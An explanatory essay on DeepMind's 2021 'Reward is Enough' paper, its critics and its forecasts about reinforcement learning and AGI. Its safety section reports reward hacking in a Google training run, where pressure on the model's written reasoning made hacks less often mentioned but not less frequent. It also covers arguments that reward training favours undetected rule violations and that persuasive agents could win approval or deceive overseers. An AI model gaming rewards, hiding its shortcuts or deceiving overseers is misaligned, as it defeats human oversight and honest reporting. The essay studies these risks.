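# "Reward is Enough" (2021) as a forecast of the route to artificial general intelligence

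## What the paper claims

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of the AI company DeepMind propose that the abilities that make up intelligence, such as perception, memory, planning and language, all serve the single goal of collecting as much reward as possible from the surrounding world. They also conjecture that a machine that learns to do this by trial and error could become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system able to achieve a wide variety of goals in different contexts. The article is both a theory of intelligence and a forecast of how engineers might build it, and a reader can accept the theory while doubting the forecast.

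The journal *Artificial Intelligence* received "Reward is Enough" in November 2020 and accepted it in May 2021. Six months before the submission, OpenAI had presented GPT-3, a large model trained on a huge body of text, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which the four authors cite. OpenAI released ChatGPT a year and a half after the journal accepted the article.

### Agents, environments and rewards

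The framework is reinforcement learning (RL), which splits the world into two parts. The agent makes decisions, and the environment is everything else. At each time step t the agent receives an observation O_t and chooses an action A_t. Its choice can depend on its whole history of observations and actions, H_t = O_1, A_1, …, O_{t−1}, A_{t−1}, O_t, so Silver and colleagues write the agent as a function α:

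A_t = α(H_t)

The environment is a second function, ε, which produces the next observation from the history, the latest action and a source of randomness η_t:

O_{t+1} = ε(H_t, A_t, η_t)

"Reward is Enough" treats only the decision-making system as the agent. In a squirrel, that system is in the brain, and the environment includes the squirrel's own paws and eyes as well as all other squirrels. The agent has limited capacity, and the environment keeps changing while it computes. If it takes too long to decide whether to run from a lion, the lion may catch it first.

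Reward is a special observation: a single number, R_t, that the agent receives at each step and that measures progress towards a goal. It too comes from the environment. The source can be a game score or an empty stomach, and it can also be a person, since the authors count a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a spoken comment as possible rewards. The agent's aim is to maximise a cumulative total, not the next reward. That total may be a plain sum over a fixed number of steps, an average per step, or a discounted sum in which later rewards count for less:

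G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + γ³R_{t+3} + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent can have 1 point now or 5 points in three steps. With γ at 0.9, the 5 points are worth 5 × 0.9³, or about 3.65, so the agent should wait. With γ at 0.5, they are worth only about 0.63, so it should take the 1 point now. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to try actions and find out what they lead to, sometimes much later.

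In most machine learning, the system does not act and then see what follows. Supervised learning trains it on examples labelled with the right answer. Pre-training, the stage that produced GPT-3, trains a model to predict a large body of existing data, mostly human text. Offline learning uses a fixed data set; in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) describe the version that applies RL methods to data collected earlier. The DeepMind authors doubt that any of these methods would be enough by itself.

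### Three claims that are easy to run together

The main claim of "Reward is Enough", the reward-is-enough hypothesis, is that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as "subserving the maximisation of reward", meaning that they help an agent gain more reward from its environment. The hypothesis is about how to explain intelligence, so it would hold equally for an agent shaped by evolution and one that an engineer had somehow written by hand.

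Silver and colleagues' other claim, called the agent conjecture here, is that powerful RL agents placed in complex environments will in practice develop sophisticated intelligence. They add that the conjecture, if true, offers "a complete pathway" to AGI.

Contemporaries did not always distinguish the paper's hypothesis from its conjecture. TechTalks headlined its article *DeepMind scientists* (2021) with the claim that reinforcement learning is enough for general AI, which is the conjecture without its hedges. That October, in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen Hanson asked Sutton why the paper had so little on how an agent builds internal models of the world. Sutton replied that it was about the problem, not solution methods: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." That is a fair account of the hypothesis, but it fits poorly with the paper's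 fourth section, which proposes RL agents as the solution.

Sutton's older "reward hypothesis" has a similar name but concerns what reward can express. It holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) traces it to 2004. In its second footnote, *Reward is Enough* warns against confusing it with the paper's own hypothesis, which concerns the abilities that arise when an agent pursues any one such goal.

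Later work shows why the footnote matters. Precup and Singh also co-wrote *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with the usual kind of reward, one that depends on the current step and not on the history. In one example, there are two situations with two possible actions in each. The designer accepts every way of behaving except taking the second action in both situations. Any reward that makes all three acceptable behaviours optimal also makes the forbidden one optimal. If the acceptable behaviours only need to beat the forbidden one, giving less reward for the second action in both situations is enough. Bowling and colleagues then worked out the conditions under which the older hypothesis holds. The preferences behind a goal must satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth about how delay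 affects preference.

None of this bears directly on the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Its examples require only that a number can represent some goals, such as reducing hunger or increasing cleanliness. To refute the hypothesis, a critic would have to find an ability that pursuing such goals cannot explain. To refute the agent conjecture, the critic would have to find a powerful RL agent that spent a long time in a rich environment and did not become intelligent.

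### Why the hypothesis is more than a truism

Some reward can be devised for any behaviour. For example, if an agent is rewarded each time it names an object correctly, perception maximises reward, and the same is true of syntax if it is rewarded for each grammatical sentence. If the hypothesis meant only this, it could never be false and would explain nothing.

Silver and colleagues grant the point and say that they intend something "much stronger". They claim that an agent rewarded only for an ordinary, practical goal will develop abilities such as perception and memory because it cannot do well at that goal without them. They also expect similar abilities to follow from many different rewards. The hypothesis has content because the reward does not directly include the abilities it is supposed to produce. A squirrel's hunger, for example, contains no bonus for remembering where the nuts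 are, so memory has to develop because it helps the squirrel find food.

### The argument, premise by premise

"Reward is Enough" starts from the claim that the natural world is so complicated that an animal needs many abilities to succeed in it. A squirrel whose reward is simply to avoid hunger, for example, needs perception to pick out good nuts, motor control to collect them, planning to choose where to bury them and memory to find them again. It also needs some social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where the hoard is. Even handling a nut is difficult when wind, snow, leaves, injury and the shape of the nut all vary.

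From there the authors infer that whatever maximises reward in such a world must have those abilities, so a single goal can account for all of them. They think this explains more than the usual practice of giving each ability its own objective. Treating vision as a classification task can describe how an animal tells crocodiles from logs, but the reward account also explains why the animal needs to, because crocodiles eat such animals. Engineers who build vision, language and planning separately then have to fit them together, and the account deals with this problem too, since the abilities would already be integrated if they all developed to serve one goal.

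"Reward is Enough" applies the same reasoning to machines with the example of a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, which a person might judge by looking in now and then. To score well, the robot must recognise dirty utensils despite clutter and glare, and remember where things go. Language also helps, because the robot can use conversation in the room to predict messes, as does the social skill to persuade young children to make less mess.

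The next premise is that the choice of reward matters little. The article gives the example of an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. At first the agent only needs to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it must find pebble beaches and understand how tides move the stones. It could collect still more by persuading people to help, using vehicles, quarrying rock and shaping it into new pebbles, inventing technology, or founding a corporation. The goal is trivial, but the abilities it calls for have no obvious limit because the difficulty comes from the world rather than the reward.

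"Reward is Enough" applies the same argument to general intelligence, which other researchers have tended to define by performance across a set of environments. Silver and colleagues think one environment and one reward are sufficient if the agent's experience is varied enough, because a long life in a rich world already involves foraging, fighting, fleeing and many other subgoals.

The earlier premises describe a successful agent, and the last explains how one could arise through learning. "Reward is Enough" argues that if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to raise its cumulative reward, it must eventually develop any ability that its environment repeatedly calls for. The paper considers trial-and-error learning the most general and scalable method because no designer can foresee everything a long-lived agent will meet. A human child may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, and may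 later face locusts, war or blindness; no brain could hold the knowledge needed for every possible life. Stated this way, the premise is nearly true by definition, so the forecast depends on whether practical agents will be able to keep improving as the premise assumes.

"Reward is Enough" makes one exception, for innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Such knowledge comes from evolution in animals and from design in machines, so on the paper's account the learner need not start as a blank slate.

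### Language as the hard case

The argument is harder to apply to language than to a squirrel gathering nuts. Satisfying hunger has no obvious connection to grammar, and by 2020 the most successful language systems predicted text rather than pursuing goals in the world. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this success, citing GPT-3 among other work, and note that a single predictive objective had brought progress on many problems that linguists and engineers used to treat separately.

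"Reward is Enough" suggests that learning only to predict language may miss some of what people do with it. People speak while doing other things, such as carrying an awkward object together, and they combine words with gestures and tone of voice. They also speak to get results, as when a salesperson adapts what they say to sell more or a politician does so to win votes. What is worth saying depends on the speaker's situation, so a miner needs words about the stability of rock and a farmer needs words about soil. Some situations are too new for any collection of text to cover, such as finding the most effective language for controlling a new disease.

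"Reward is Enough" treats an utterance as an action like any other. An agent that understands a shouted warning avoids harm, and one that can say "fetch" to a dog gets an object without walking over to it. If food depends on following complicated directions or negotiating with neighbours, hunger alone creates pressure towards complicated language. The paper traces this idea to the behaviourism of B. F. Skinner, though RL differs in letting the agent build and use internal states. It explains why an agent would benefit from language, but reports no agent that acquired a human language this way.

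### The evidence offered

The paper's main example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Researchers had previously divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, with a different technique for each. AlphaZero had one reward, the result of the game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules but no human games. A neural network took in a board position and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search used both to explore possible continuations and pick a move. AlphaZero played itself in this way, and after each game, training pushed the network's estimates towards the actual result and its move probabilities towards the search's choices.

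After four hours of training, AlphaZero had overtaken Stockfish, then a world-champion chess program, and it lost none of the 100 games in a match between them. It lost eight of 100 games to Elmo, the shogi champion program, and won 60 of 100 at Go against an earlier DeepMind program. During training it also discovered the twelve most popular human chess openings on its own. This is the effect the hypothesis describes, since nobody rewarded openings. However, the team trained a separate copy for each game, so the algorithm was general but no single agent was. Each copy also worked in a small environment whose rules it was given from the start.

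Silver and colleagues also point to a DeepMind agent that learned Atari video games by maximising the score. They say it picked up aspects of object recognition, navigation and motor control, depending on what each game required. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* rates the agent on a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%.

The robotic evidence is the closest to the squirrel example. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained robot arms to pick up objects using camera images. The reward was 1 if the gripper held something above a certain height at the end of an attempt and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for each extra step. Seven robots made more than 580,000 attempts over several weeks. Training on stored attempts alone produced a system that beat strong earlier ones, and a moderate amount of fresh practice raised its success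 rate to 96% on objects it had never seen. The system also learned to nudge objects into better positions, probe for a good hold and try again after a slip, none of which was directly rewarded.

In all three cases, unrewarded skills develop from a simple reward, which supports the hypothesis on a small scale. The cases are much weaker evidence about general intelligence, and *Reward is Enough* describes their settings as far narrower than the ones animals face. In a set of McGill University course slides, also titled *Reward is Enough*, the lecturer writes that the natural world is rich enough for the idea to work, but that most environments in RL research are "definitely NOT".

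### What the authors leave open

Silver and colleagues give no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, meaning how much experience an agent needs to learn something. They accept that how fast and how much an agent learns will depend on its environment, its algorithm and the assumptions built into it, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. The examples suggest that agents can need a lot of experience. Learning a single skill took half a million grasps, and AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions for each game it learned, counting repeats.

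"Reward is Enough" also leaves open how to build the agent. It says a good agent might need "as-yet-undiscovered algorithms", and calls how to maximise reward effectively the central question of RL. The paper allows the agent to learn from more than the reward itself. The agent may predict its future observations, build a model of the world to plan with, or watch other agents, so long as this helps it gain more reward in the end.

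## Objections to the paper's premises

Critics responded to "Reward is Enough" within months, and most disputed its premises rather than its forecast. Some of their objections, if correct, would refute the paper's theory of intelligence, while others count only against using reward maximization to build intelligent machines.

### Circularity

Herbert Roitblat, writing in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, reduces the paper to three propositions: maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and success at a goal is measured by reward. He says that together they explain the ability to gain reward by the gaining of reward. He compares this to the student in a Molière play who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

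Sutton more or less accepts the objection's point about definitions. In the AIhub conversation, he told Hanson that anything with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". But the paper's claims about particular abilities, such as the squirrel's memory, do not follow from that definition, so the charge of circularity does not apply to them.

Roitblat also complains that Silver and colleagues repeat a mistake from evolutionary biology, and this objection is harder to answer. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin described the mistake in 1979 as assigning a purpose to a trait after the fact. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces where two arches meet. Any building with arches in that arrangement has spandrels, though a visitor who saw the fine decoration on these might suppose that the architect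 wanted surfaces to decorate. An ability could be a by-product in the same way. Roitblat also recalls Noam Chomsky's objection to Skinner. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", the behaviourist infers that some feature of the painting was associated with a past reward for saying so, and would have inferred the same if the person had said "hideous".

Hanson raised a similar worry with Sutton, that people write, sing and dance for rewards that don't seem to exist. Sutton strongly disagreed, pointing out that evolution produced all the variety of living things from the simple goal of reproduction. He later added that "we don't know what our rewards are", and that they probably include a wish to understand the world apart from any immediate benefit. That may well be true of people, but it partly supports Roitblat's objection. If a theorist can add an unobserved reward whenever an ability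 has no obvious use, no human or animal ability can count against the hypothesis.

AlphaZero and the robot arms are better evidence than the paper's discussion of squirrels, because an engineer writes down a machine's reward before learning starts. However, they cover a much smaller part of intelligence.

### What reward has to choose from

Roitblat also argues that reward selects among behaviours but cannot create them. In evolution, mutation and the mixing of parents' genes supply the variety, and selection acts on it. A mouse in a cave does not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful that would be. In AI, he says, the designers supply the possible actions. He thinks the classic experiments on animal learning hid this dependence. Rats touch levers and pigeons peck a lit key in a dark box even without a reward, so the experimenters had happened to choose behaviour that the animals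 already produced.

Roitblat's main example is AlphaZero. DeepMind gave it the rules, the tree search, the self-play procedure and a network built to rate moves, so the program never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that stones can't be stacked. Roitblat sees no evidence that the same design could learn Monopoly. He largely credits the program's achievement to the people who reduced Go and chess to search problems, whereas a general intelligence would have to work out for itself how to represent a new problem.

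Sutton's best answer in the AIhub conversation explains how one reward at the end of a game can teach so much. The learner builds a value function, an estimate of the reward still to come. In chess the reward is zero until the game ends, but the estimate rises or falls with each move, and temporal-difference learning, the method Sutton describes, uses each change as immediate feedback. He says AlphaZero started with only the goal of winning and learned subtle concepts such as the safety of the king.

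Selecting among elementary actions can produce behaviour that is new in any ordinary sense, if those actions are rich enough. AlphaZero chose among legal moves, and every chess strategy is a sequence of legal moves, so it could learn king safety without anyone supplying that as an option. The robot arms that learned to nudge objects apart also did so with gripper movements that their engineers had supplied. The mouse cannot learn to fly because no sequence of its movements adds up to flight.

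Even if a set of elementary actions contains every useful behaviour, it may be so large that trial and error never finds one, and a learner that has never collected a reward has nothing to reinforce. AlphaZero's designers narrowed its problem by giving it the rules, a search procedure and self-play. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, since Silver and colleagues allow for knowledge that comes from evolution or design. It is a stronger objection to the agent conjecture, because if people have to narrow every new kind of problem, much of the generality comes from them. Researchers have since asked the same question about language models, namely whether reward teaches a model anything that its pre-training did not.

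### Evolution's reward and the animal's

Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, objects that the paper conflates two processes that could both count as learning from reward. One is evolution, if we treat it as trial and error with reproductive success as the reward. The other is learning within an animal's lifetime, where the brain chemical dopamine helps to carry the learning signal. He says the claim that reward is enough is trivial when applied to evolution, because everyone already accepts that natural selection was enough to produce perception and language, but he thinks it is mostly false when applied to a single lifetime.

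He asks the reader to design the brain of a bird that must learn to sing. The brain already contains a circuit that judges how good a song is, so the obvious rule is to give more reward for a better song. But the bird also decides how to spend its day. A bad singer gets little reward from practising and will go foraging, although it needs the practice most. The designer could reverse the rule and give more reward for a worse song, but then the bird would be rewarded for singing badly. Rewarding improvement does not work either, because a bird that improves slowly would find practice dull when it ought to keep going.

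The solution is to use two reward signals. The part of the brain that controls the voice gets more reward for a better song, and the part that plans the day gets more reward for practising when the song is poor. Byrnes, citing work by the neuroscientists Fee and Goldberg, says that evolution produced this solution.

A defender of the paper could answer that a single reward would be enough if it were given for the right outcome. If singing well eventually wins a mate, then the total reward over a lifetime already includes the benefit of practice, and the conflict disappears. However, the bird would have to connect this morning's practice with a success many months away, and it may not get many chances to learn the connection. Byrnes mentions "Don't die" as another goal that makes a poor learning signal within a lifetime, since no animal can learn from its own death.

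In his other example, about perception, Byrnes imagines a man called Ned whose whole brain follows one rule: when something very bad happens, adjust every connection to make it less likely to happen again. On a camping trip, Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The rule makes camping less attractive to him, as its designer wanted. It also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. All three changes reduce the chance of another fright, but the last two leave him worse off.

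Byrnes concludes that perception has to learn from something other than the main reward. He says that in brains, low-level sensory processing seems to learn by predicting its own input, and the brainstem circuits that calculate reward do not seem to learn at all.

The spider example depends on where the reward comes from. Ned's punishment is the fright, which he can avoid by not recognising the spider. If the punishment were the bite, he would gain nothing by failing to see it coming. Silver and colleagues put the source of reward in the environment, which is closer to the case of the bite. But an animal's brain has to work out many of its rewards from its own senses, and for those rewards Byrnes is right that something has to keep wishful thinking from distorting perception.

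He also anticipates the reply that a system with all these parts is still a more sophisticated form of reinforcement learning. "Reward is Enough" supports that reply, since it allows for agents that predict observations and build models. So does Sutton, who told Hanson in the AIhub conversation that reward specifies the problem well enough to drive the agent to build a model: "You need a model in order to get a reward." On this reading, a visual system that learns only by prediction is consistent with the hypothesis, because it still serves the animal's reward.

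Byrnes says he would accept a broad reading of the hypothesis, in which some parts of a machine may learn from signals other than reward, but that neither the text nor the title gave him that impression. The broad reading also doesn't specify how an engineer should train the machine. It covers a machine that learned almost everything by prediction and a little from reward, as well as one that learned almost everything from reward. Byrnes expected AGI to include an RL algorithm that chooses its actions and even its thoughts. He disagreed only with the claim that such an algorithm would need no other components.

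### One number or several

Silver and colleagues deal with conflicting goals by giving each a weight and adding them up. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) object that the sum loses information and rules out some good compromises. They would give the agent several rewards and keep them separate.

Suppose a household robot can cook and clean, and has three policies, or ways of behaving, to choose from:

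| Policy | Cooking | Cleaning | Equal weights | Lower score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only cook | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Only clean | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Do some of both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Let w be the weight on cooking and 1 − w the weight on cleaning. A policy of only cooking then scores 10w, a policy of only cleaning scores 10(1 − w), and a compromise of doing some of both scores 4 whatever the weights are. The compromise can't win, because 10w and 10(1 − w) would both have to be below 4, which would require w to be both below 0.4 and above 0.6. Yet a household that cares most about whichever job goes worse would choose the compromise, since the other two policies leave one job undone.

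This rules out weighted sums, but not every single-number reward. The household could give the robot one reward at the end of the day, equal to the lower of the two totals. The three policies would then earn 0, 0 and 4. A robot that tossed a coin each morning to choose between cooking and cleaning would average 5 on each job over time, but would still earn 0 every day. The robot has to keep track of both totals to earn this reward, because the value of cooking another meal depends on how much cleaning it has done. The paper's agent can do this, since its actions may depend on its whole history.

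Vamplew and colleagues also favor separate rewards because a strict priority, such as putting any gain in safety ahead of any gain in speed, cannot in general be expressed as a single number. Separate rewards also make it easier to adapt. A robot that has learned about cooking and cleaning separately can adjust almost at once when the household changes its priorities, while one that has seen only the combined reward has less information to work from. This advantage is real but smaller than it sounds, because the paper's agent observes the kitchen as well as the reward and could use a model of the kitchen to plan again.

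Critics also say that brains show no sign of a single reward. Pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait, and the value the brain puts on food or water changes with how hungry or thirsty the animal is. Dopamine is not that single reward, because it signals the difference between expected and actual reward. But a changing value is compatible with a single numerical reward. The paper treats the animal's body as part of the environment, so a drink can bring more reward when the animal is thirsty.

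Sutton defends the single number in the AIhub conversation by arguing that people make such trade-offs all the time. Someone who wants both a fancy car and a nice house, but can't afford both, chooses between them. Sutton treats the car and the house as strategies for getting one underlying reward. He does not claim to have proved this, and calls the single number his "null hypothesis", which he will keep for as long as he can.

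People do choose between outcomes, but a single number can represent their preferences only if they choose consistently. Bowling and colleagues worked out the conditions. A person must be able to compare any two outcomes, even if only to be indifferent between them, and their preferences must not be circular. If they prefer an apple to a banana, they must also prefer a gamble between the apple and some chocolate to the same gamble with the banana replacing the apple. For any three outcomes, they must find some gamble between the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one.

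If preferences meet these four conditions, a suitable reward exists, but it may depend on everything that has happened so far, as the robot's lower total does. If they also meet the fifth, the reward needs to depend only on the current step. This condition requires that putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. The factor serves as the discount γ. It can vary from step to step because, as Pitis showed in 2019, a fixed discount cannot capture every preference that seems rational.

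Some sensible goals break these conditions. Bowling and colleagues give the example of an agent that must maximise one score while keeping the average of another at zero or above. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a taxi must maximise its earnings under such a rule for safety. Route A earns 1 with a safety score of 0, while route B earns 3 with a safety score of −1. B breaks the rule, so the owner prefers A. Route C earns nothing and has a safety score of +1. If the taxi tosses a coin to choose between A and C, it earns 0.5 on average with an average safety score of 0.5. If it tosses a coin between B and C, it earns 1.5 on average with an average safety score of 0, which meets the rule, so the owner prefers this gamble. Mixing each route with C has reversed the owner's preference between A and B, which violates the condition about gambles.

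Bowling and colleagues also discuss a 2022 proof by Miura that several rewards can express more goals than a single reward can, if each reward depends only on the current step. They note that the extra goals break at least one of the five conditions. It is a matter of judgement whether this counts against the goals or the conditions, since an owner who wants a rule about average safety is not obviously irrational.

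The taxi's rule may be a counterexample to Sutton's older reward hypothesis, which covers every goal, but not to the 2021 paper, which requires only that a number can express some goals. Vamplew and colleagues come closest to a counterexample to the paper when they discuss language. They accept that agents with one reward can develop language, but doubt that a single reward accounts for its more sophisticated uses, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust. A reward that adds up over a long life seems able to cover that case, because an agent that misleads people today loses their help later.

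They also concede that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, as animals did under evolution. Their case for building in separate rewards from the start therefore rests on practicality, and it is a good case as engineering advice.

### Safety

Vamplew and colleagues have another objection, which applies even if the hypothesis is true. If almost any reward will produce intelligence, a machine's intelligence is no assurance that its goal is good. Silver and colleagues present the growing powers of their pebble collector as a success, but Vamplew and colleagues compare it to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine tasked with making paperclips enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources. They find it concerning that a paper calling for AGI does not acknowledge questions of safety and ethics, and add that it gives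 no guidance on which reward would suit human interests.

"Reward is Enough" comes closest to answering this objection by suggesting that people can supply the reward. A robot that depends on its owner's approval has a reason to do what the owner wants. But Silver and colleagues also expect their agents to become skilled at persuasion, and a persuasive robot can win approval without doing better work. Human approval therefore becomes a weaker guarantee of good behavior as agents gain the abilities the hypothesis predicts.

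A training run at Google shows a related problem. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. In training, they sometimes take shortcuts that earn reward without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

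In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning was what stopped the model from mentioning them. The run did not contribute to any released model, and the system was a language model, not an agent that had learned everything from reward. Even so, the pressure made the cheating harder to see but no less common.

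Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that when breaking a safety rule earns more reward even after penalties, training on reward can teach an agent to treat the rule as an obstacle. However, Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

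In 2021, Byrnes imagined an AI that is designing a solar panel and reporting on its work. If one reward shapes both its plans and its words, it may learn to say whatever advances the design. As a precaution, he suggested training the part that chooses the words on a separate signal that rewards only clear and honest communication.

Vamplew and colleagues would go further and give safety its own score throughout, with human overseers able to change the balance between goals. Their agent would also stop or ask for help when it met an unfamiliar conflict, such as one caused by a parrot loose in an automated factory. But separate scores help only if the safety score measures the right thing. Vamplew and colleagues also accept that a machine much more intelligent than its overseers might be able to deceive them.

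## What the paper predicts about the route to AGI

"Reward is Enough" gives no date, probability or milestone for AGI. Its forecast consists of one claim about what reinforcement learning agents will do and four doubts about the alternatives, mostly in its closing discussion.

### Five predictions and their tests

The central prediction is the agent conjecture, which Silver and colleagues say would offer "a complete pathway" to AGI. An agent that learned from reward in a rich environment, and could then pursue many different goals there, would be strong evidence for it. Evidence against it is harder to get. The paper does not specify how powerful the agent must be or how complex its environment, so a defender can blame any failure on a weak agent or a simple environment. A long run of failures would still be some evidence against the conjecture, especially if agents' abilities stopped broadening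 even as researchers built larger agents and richer environments.

Silver and colleagues expect the path to general intelligence to be "quite robust to the choice of reward signal", which is easier to test than the rest of their prediction. Researchers could put copies of an agent in the same rich world, reward each copy for something different, and compare what the copies learn. If only a carefully designed reward produced broad abilities, the paper would be wrong on this point.

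"Reward is Enough" doubts that prediction is sufficient, because it helps an agent understand its experience but gives it no "principle for action selection". This is almost a point of logic, since a forecast of rain doesn't determine whether anyone should take an umbrella. The distinction is less clear for language models, because they predict words, and producing the predicted word is an action. If a system trained only to predict pursued a goal through a long series of unexpected setbacks, that would be evidence against the paper. A defender could reply that the system was copying the goals of the people who wrote its training text.

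"Reward is Enough" suggests that imitation may be "limited in scope to the behaviours already known and exhibited by humans". A new proof or design from a model trained only on human data would count against this. The claim would gain support if such models levelled off at roughly the standard of the people they copied, and went further only after training on reward. Some results would be ambiguous. For example, a model that had studied thousands of chess players might beat them all by avoiding mistakes that only some of them make, without using any new strategy.

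Silver and colleagues suggest that offline learning may only be enough for problems "already to a large extent solved within the available data". A large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester, whereas an agent that acts can find the gaps in its knowledge and try something new. The robot arms fit this pattern on a small scale, since fresh practice improved on what they had learned from stored attempts. A system would refute the claim if it learned from a fixed data set and solved a problem that nothing in the data came close to solving. It is hard to establish that nothing came close when the data set is much of the internet.

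The most cautious of the five predictions is that language modelling "by itself may not be sufficient" for everything people do with language. A model that could match a good salesperson's results after training only on text would be evidence against this. Models that wrote fluently but sold little until they learned from their own successes and failures would be evidence for it.

GPT-3 was a predictor, an imitator, an offline learner and a language model, so a similar model that became generally intelligent without any training on reward would count against all four doubts. A model with even a little reward training would not be a clean test of any of them.

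### Enough, necessary and first

The title claims only that reward is enough. If a company built an AGI mostly from human text next year, it could still be true that an RL agent would have reached AGI eventually.

"Reward is Enough" also suggests, more tentatively, that learning from reward is necessary for AGI. It says reinforcement learning agents "may be the only feasible solutions" in environments as complex as the natural world. An AGI that had never learned by trial and error would refute this suggestion but leave open whether reward is enough.

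Silver and colleagues make no claim about which method will produce AGI first. Their view that trial and error scales best doesn't imply that it will be first, since a method that scales well can start slowly, and another can produce AGI before it catches up.

### Text first, then reward

Companies now pre-train their leading models on human text and then train them on reward. Whether such a model fits the agent conjecture depends on how strictly one reads the paper.

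On a strict reading of "Reward is Enough", the agent learns from reward from the start and gets no human data. The paper favors "placing faith in experience" over "placing faith in the designer's foreknowledge", and predicts that RL agents will work across many rewards and environments "with minimal or even zero modification". It also says that the assumptions researchers introduce to make learning easier "may simply side-step the difficulties", and pre-training on human text could be seen as side-stepping them. If this reading is right, neither the successes nor the failures of today's pre-trained models are evidence about the conjecture.

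On a broad reading, any component fits the forecast as long as it serves reward. "Reward is Enough" says an agent "may make use of additional experiential signals", and it lists "teachers, toys, tools, or libraries" among the things that shape a human brain. Everything a model learns in pre-training could also count as the innate knowledge that the paper allows for, because the model has it before it starts to act.

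The passages about libraries and innate knowledge support the broad reading less than they seem to. A child in a library already has goals and can choose what to read, while pre-training feeds a model text before it has any reward to pursue. "Reward is Enough" also expected innate knowledge to be limited, partly by "the difficulty of constructing useful prior knowledge", but pre-training has turned out to be a way of constructing an enormous amount of it. The paper's definitions can accommodate this result, but the paper did not predict it.

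The broad reading also removes most of the forecast's content. Under it, the forecast would be correct whether a system got 99% of its ability from text and 1% from reward, or got everything from reward, so it wouldn't help an engineer decide whether to spend money on text or on environments. It rules out little more than an AGI with no reward training. That was a real prediction in 2021, since GPT-3 had none, but it is much weaker than "a complete pathway". Testing a stronger claim requires measuring how much ability reward adds to a pre-trained model, and whether it keeps adding more as reward training grows.

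### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton made a bolder forecast in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which they wrote without Singh and Precup. They write that RL agents had mastered Go, StarCraft and many other games but "did not leap the gap" from simulators to open-ended real-world problems. Language models trained on human data achieved far greater breadth, and most of the field switched to them. Their account implies that learning from reward alone was not the first route to broad ability.

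Silver and Sutton argue that developers have used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will, and that this data does not contain new theorems and technologies. They conclude that agents will have to produce their own data by acting and observing the results, and they expect this experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data". Unlike most claims in the 2021 paper, this prediction is one an outsider could check, by comparing the amounts of the two kinds of data.

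Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The strict reading of the reward-is-enough hypothesis would exclude AlphaProof because it learned from human work first. In a footnote, Silver and Sutton say that the hypothesis may cover "environments containing human interaction and rewards based on human feedback".

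They expect agents to learn continuously for months or years, whereas a chatbot mostly starts afresh with each conversation. These agents would operate computers and laboratory equipment, and would plan by predicting the effects of their actions. Their rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they would measure what an action led to. A grounded reward can still come from a person, such as someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted. An expert's score based only on reading the recipe would be a prejudgement.

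Silver and Sutton think prejudgement limits an agent, because the agent cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives the example of a move that DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The expert commentators were sure the move was a mistake, but it proved key to winning the game. If they had scored AlphaGo's moves during training, they might have taught it not to play that one.

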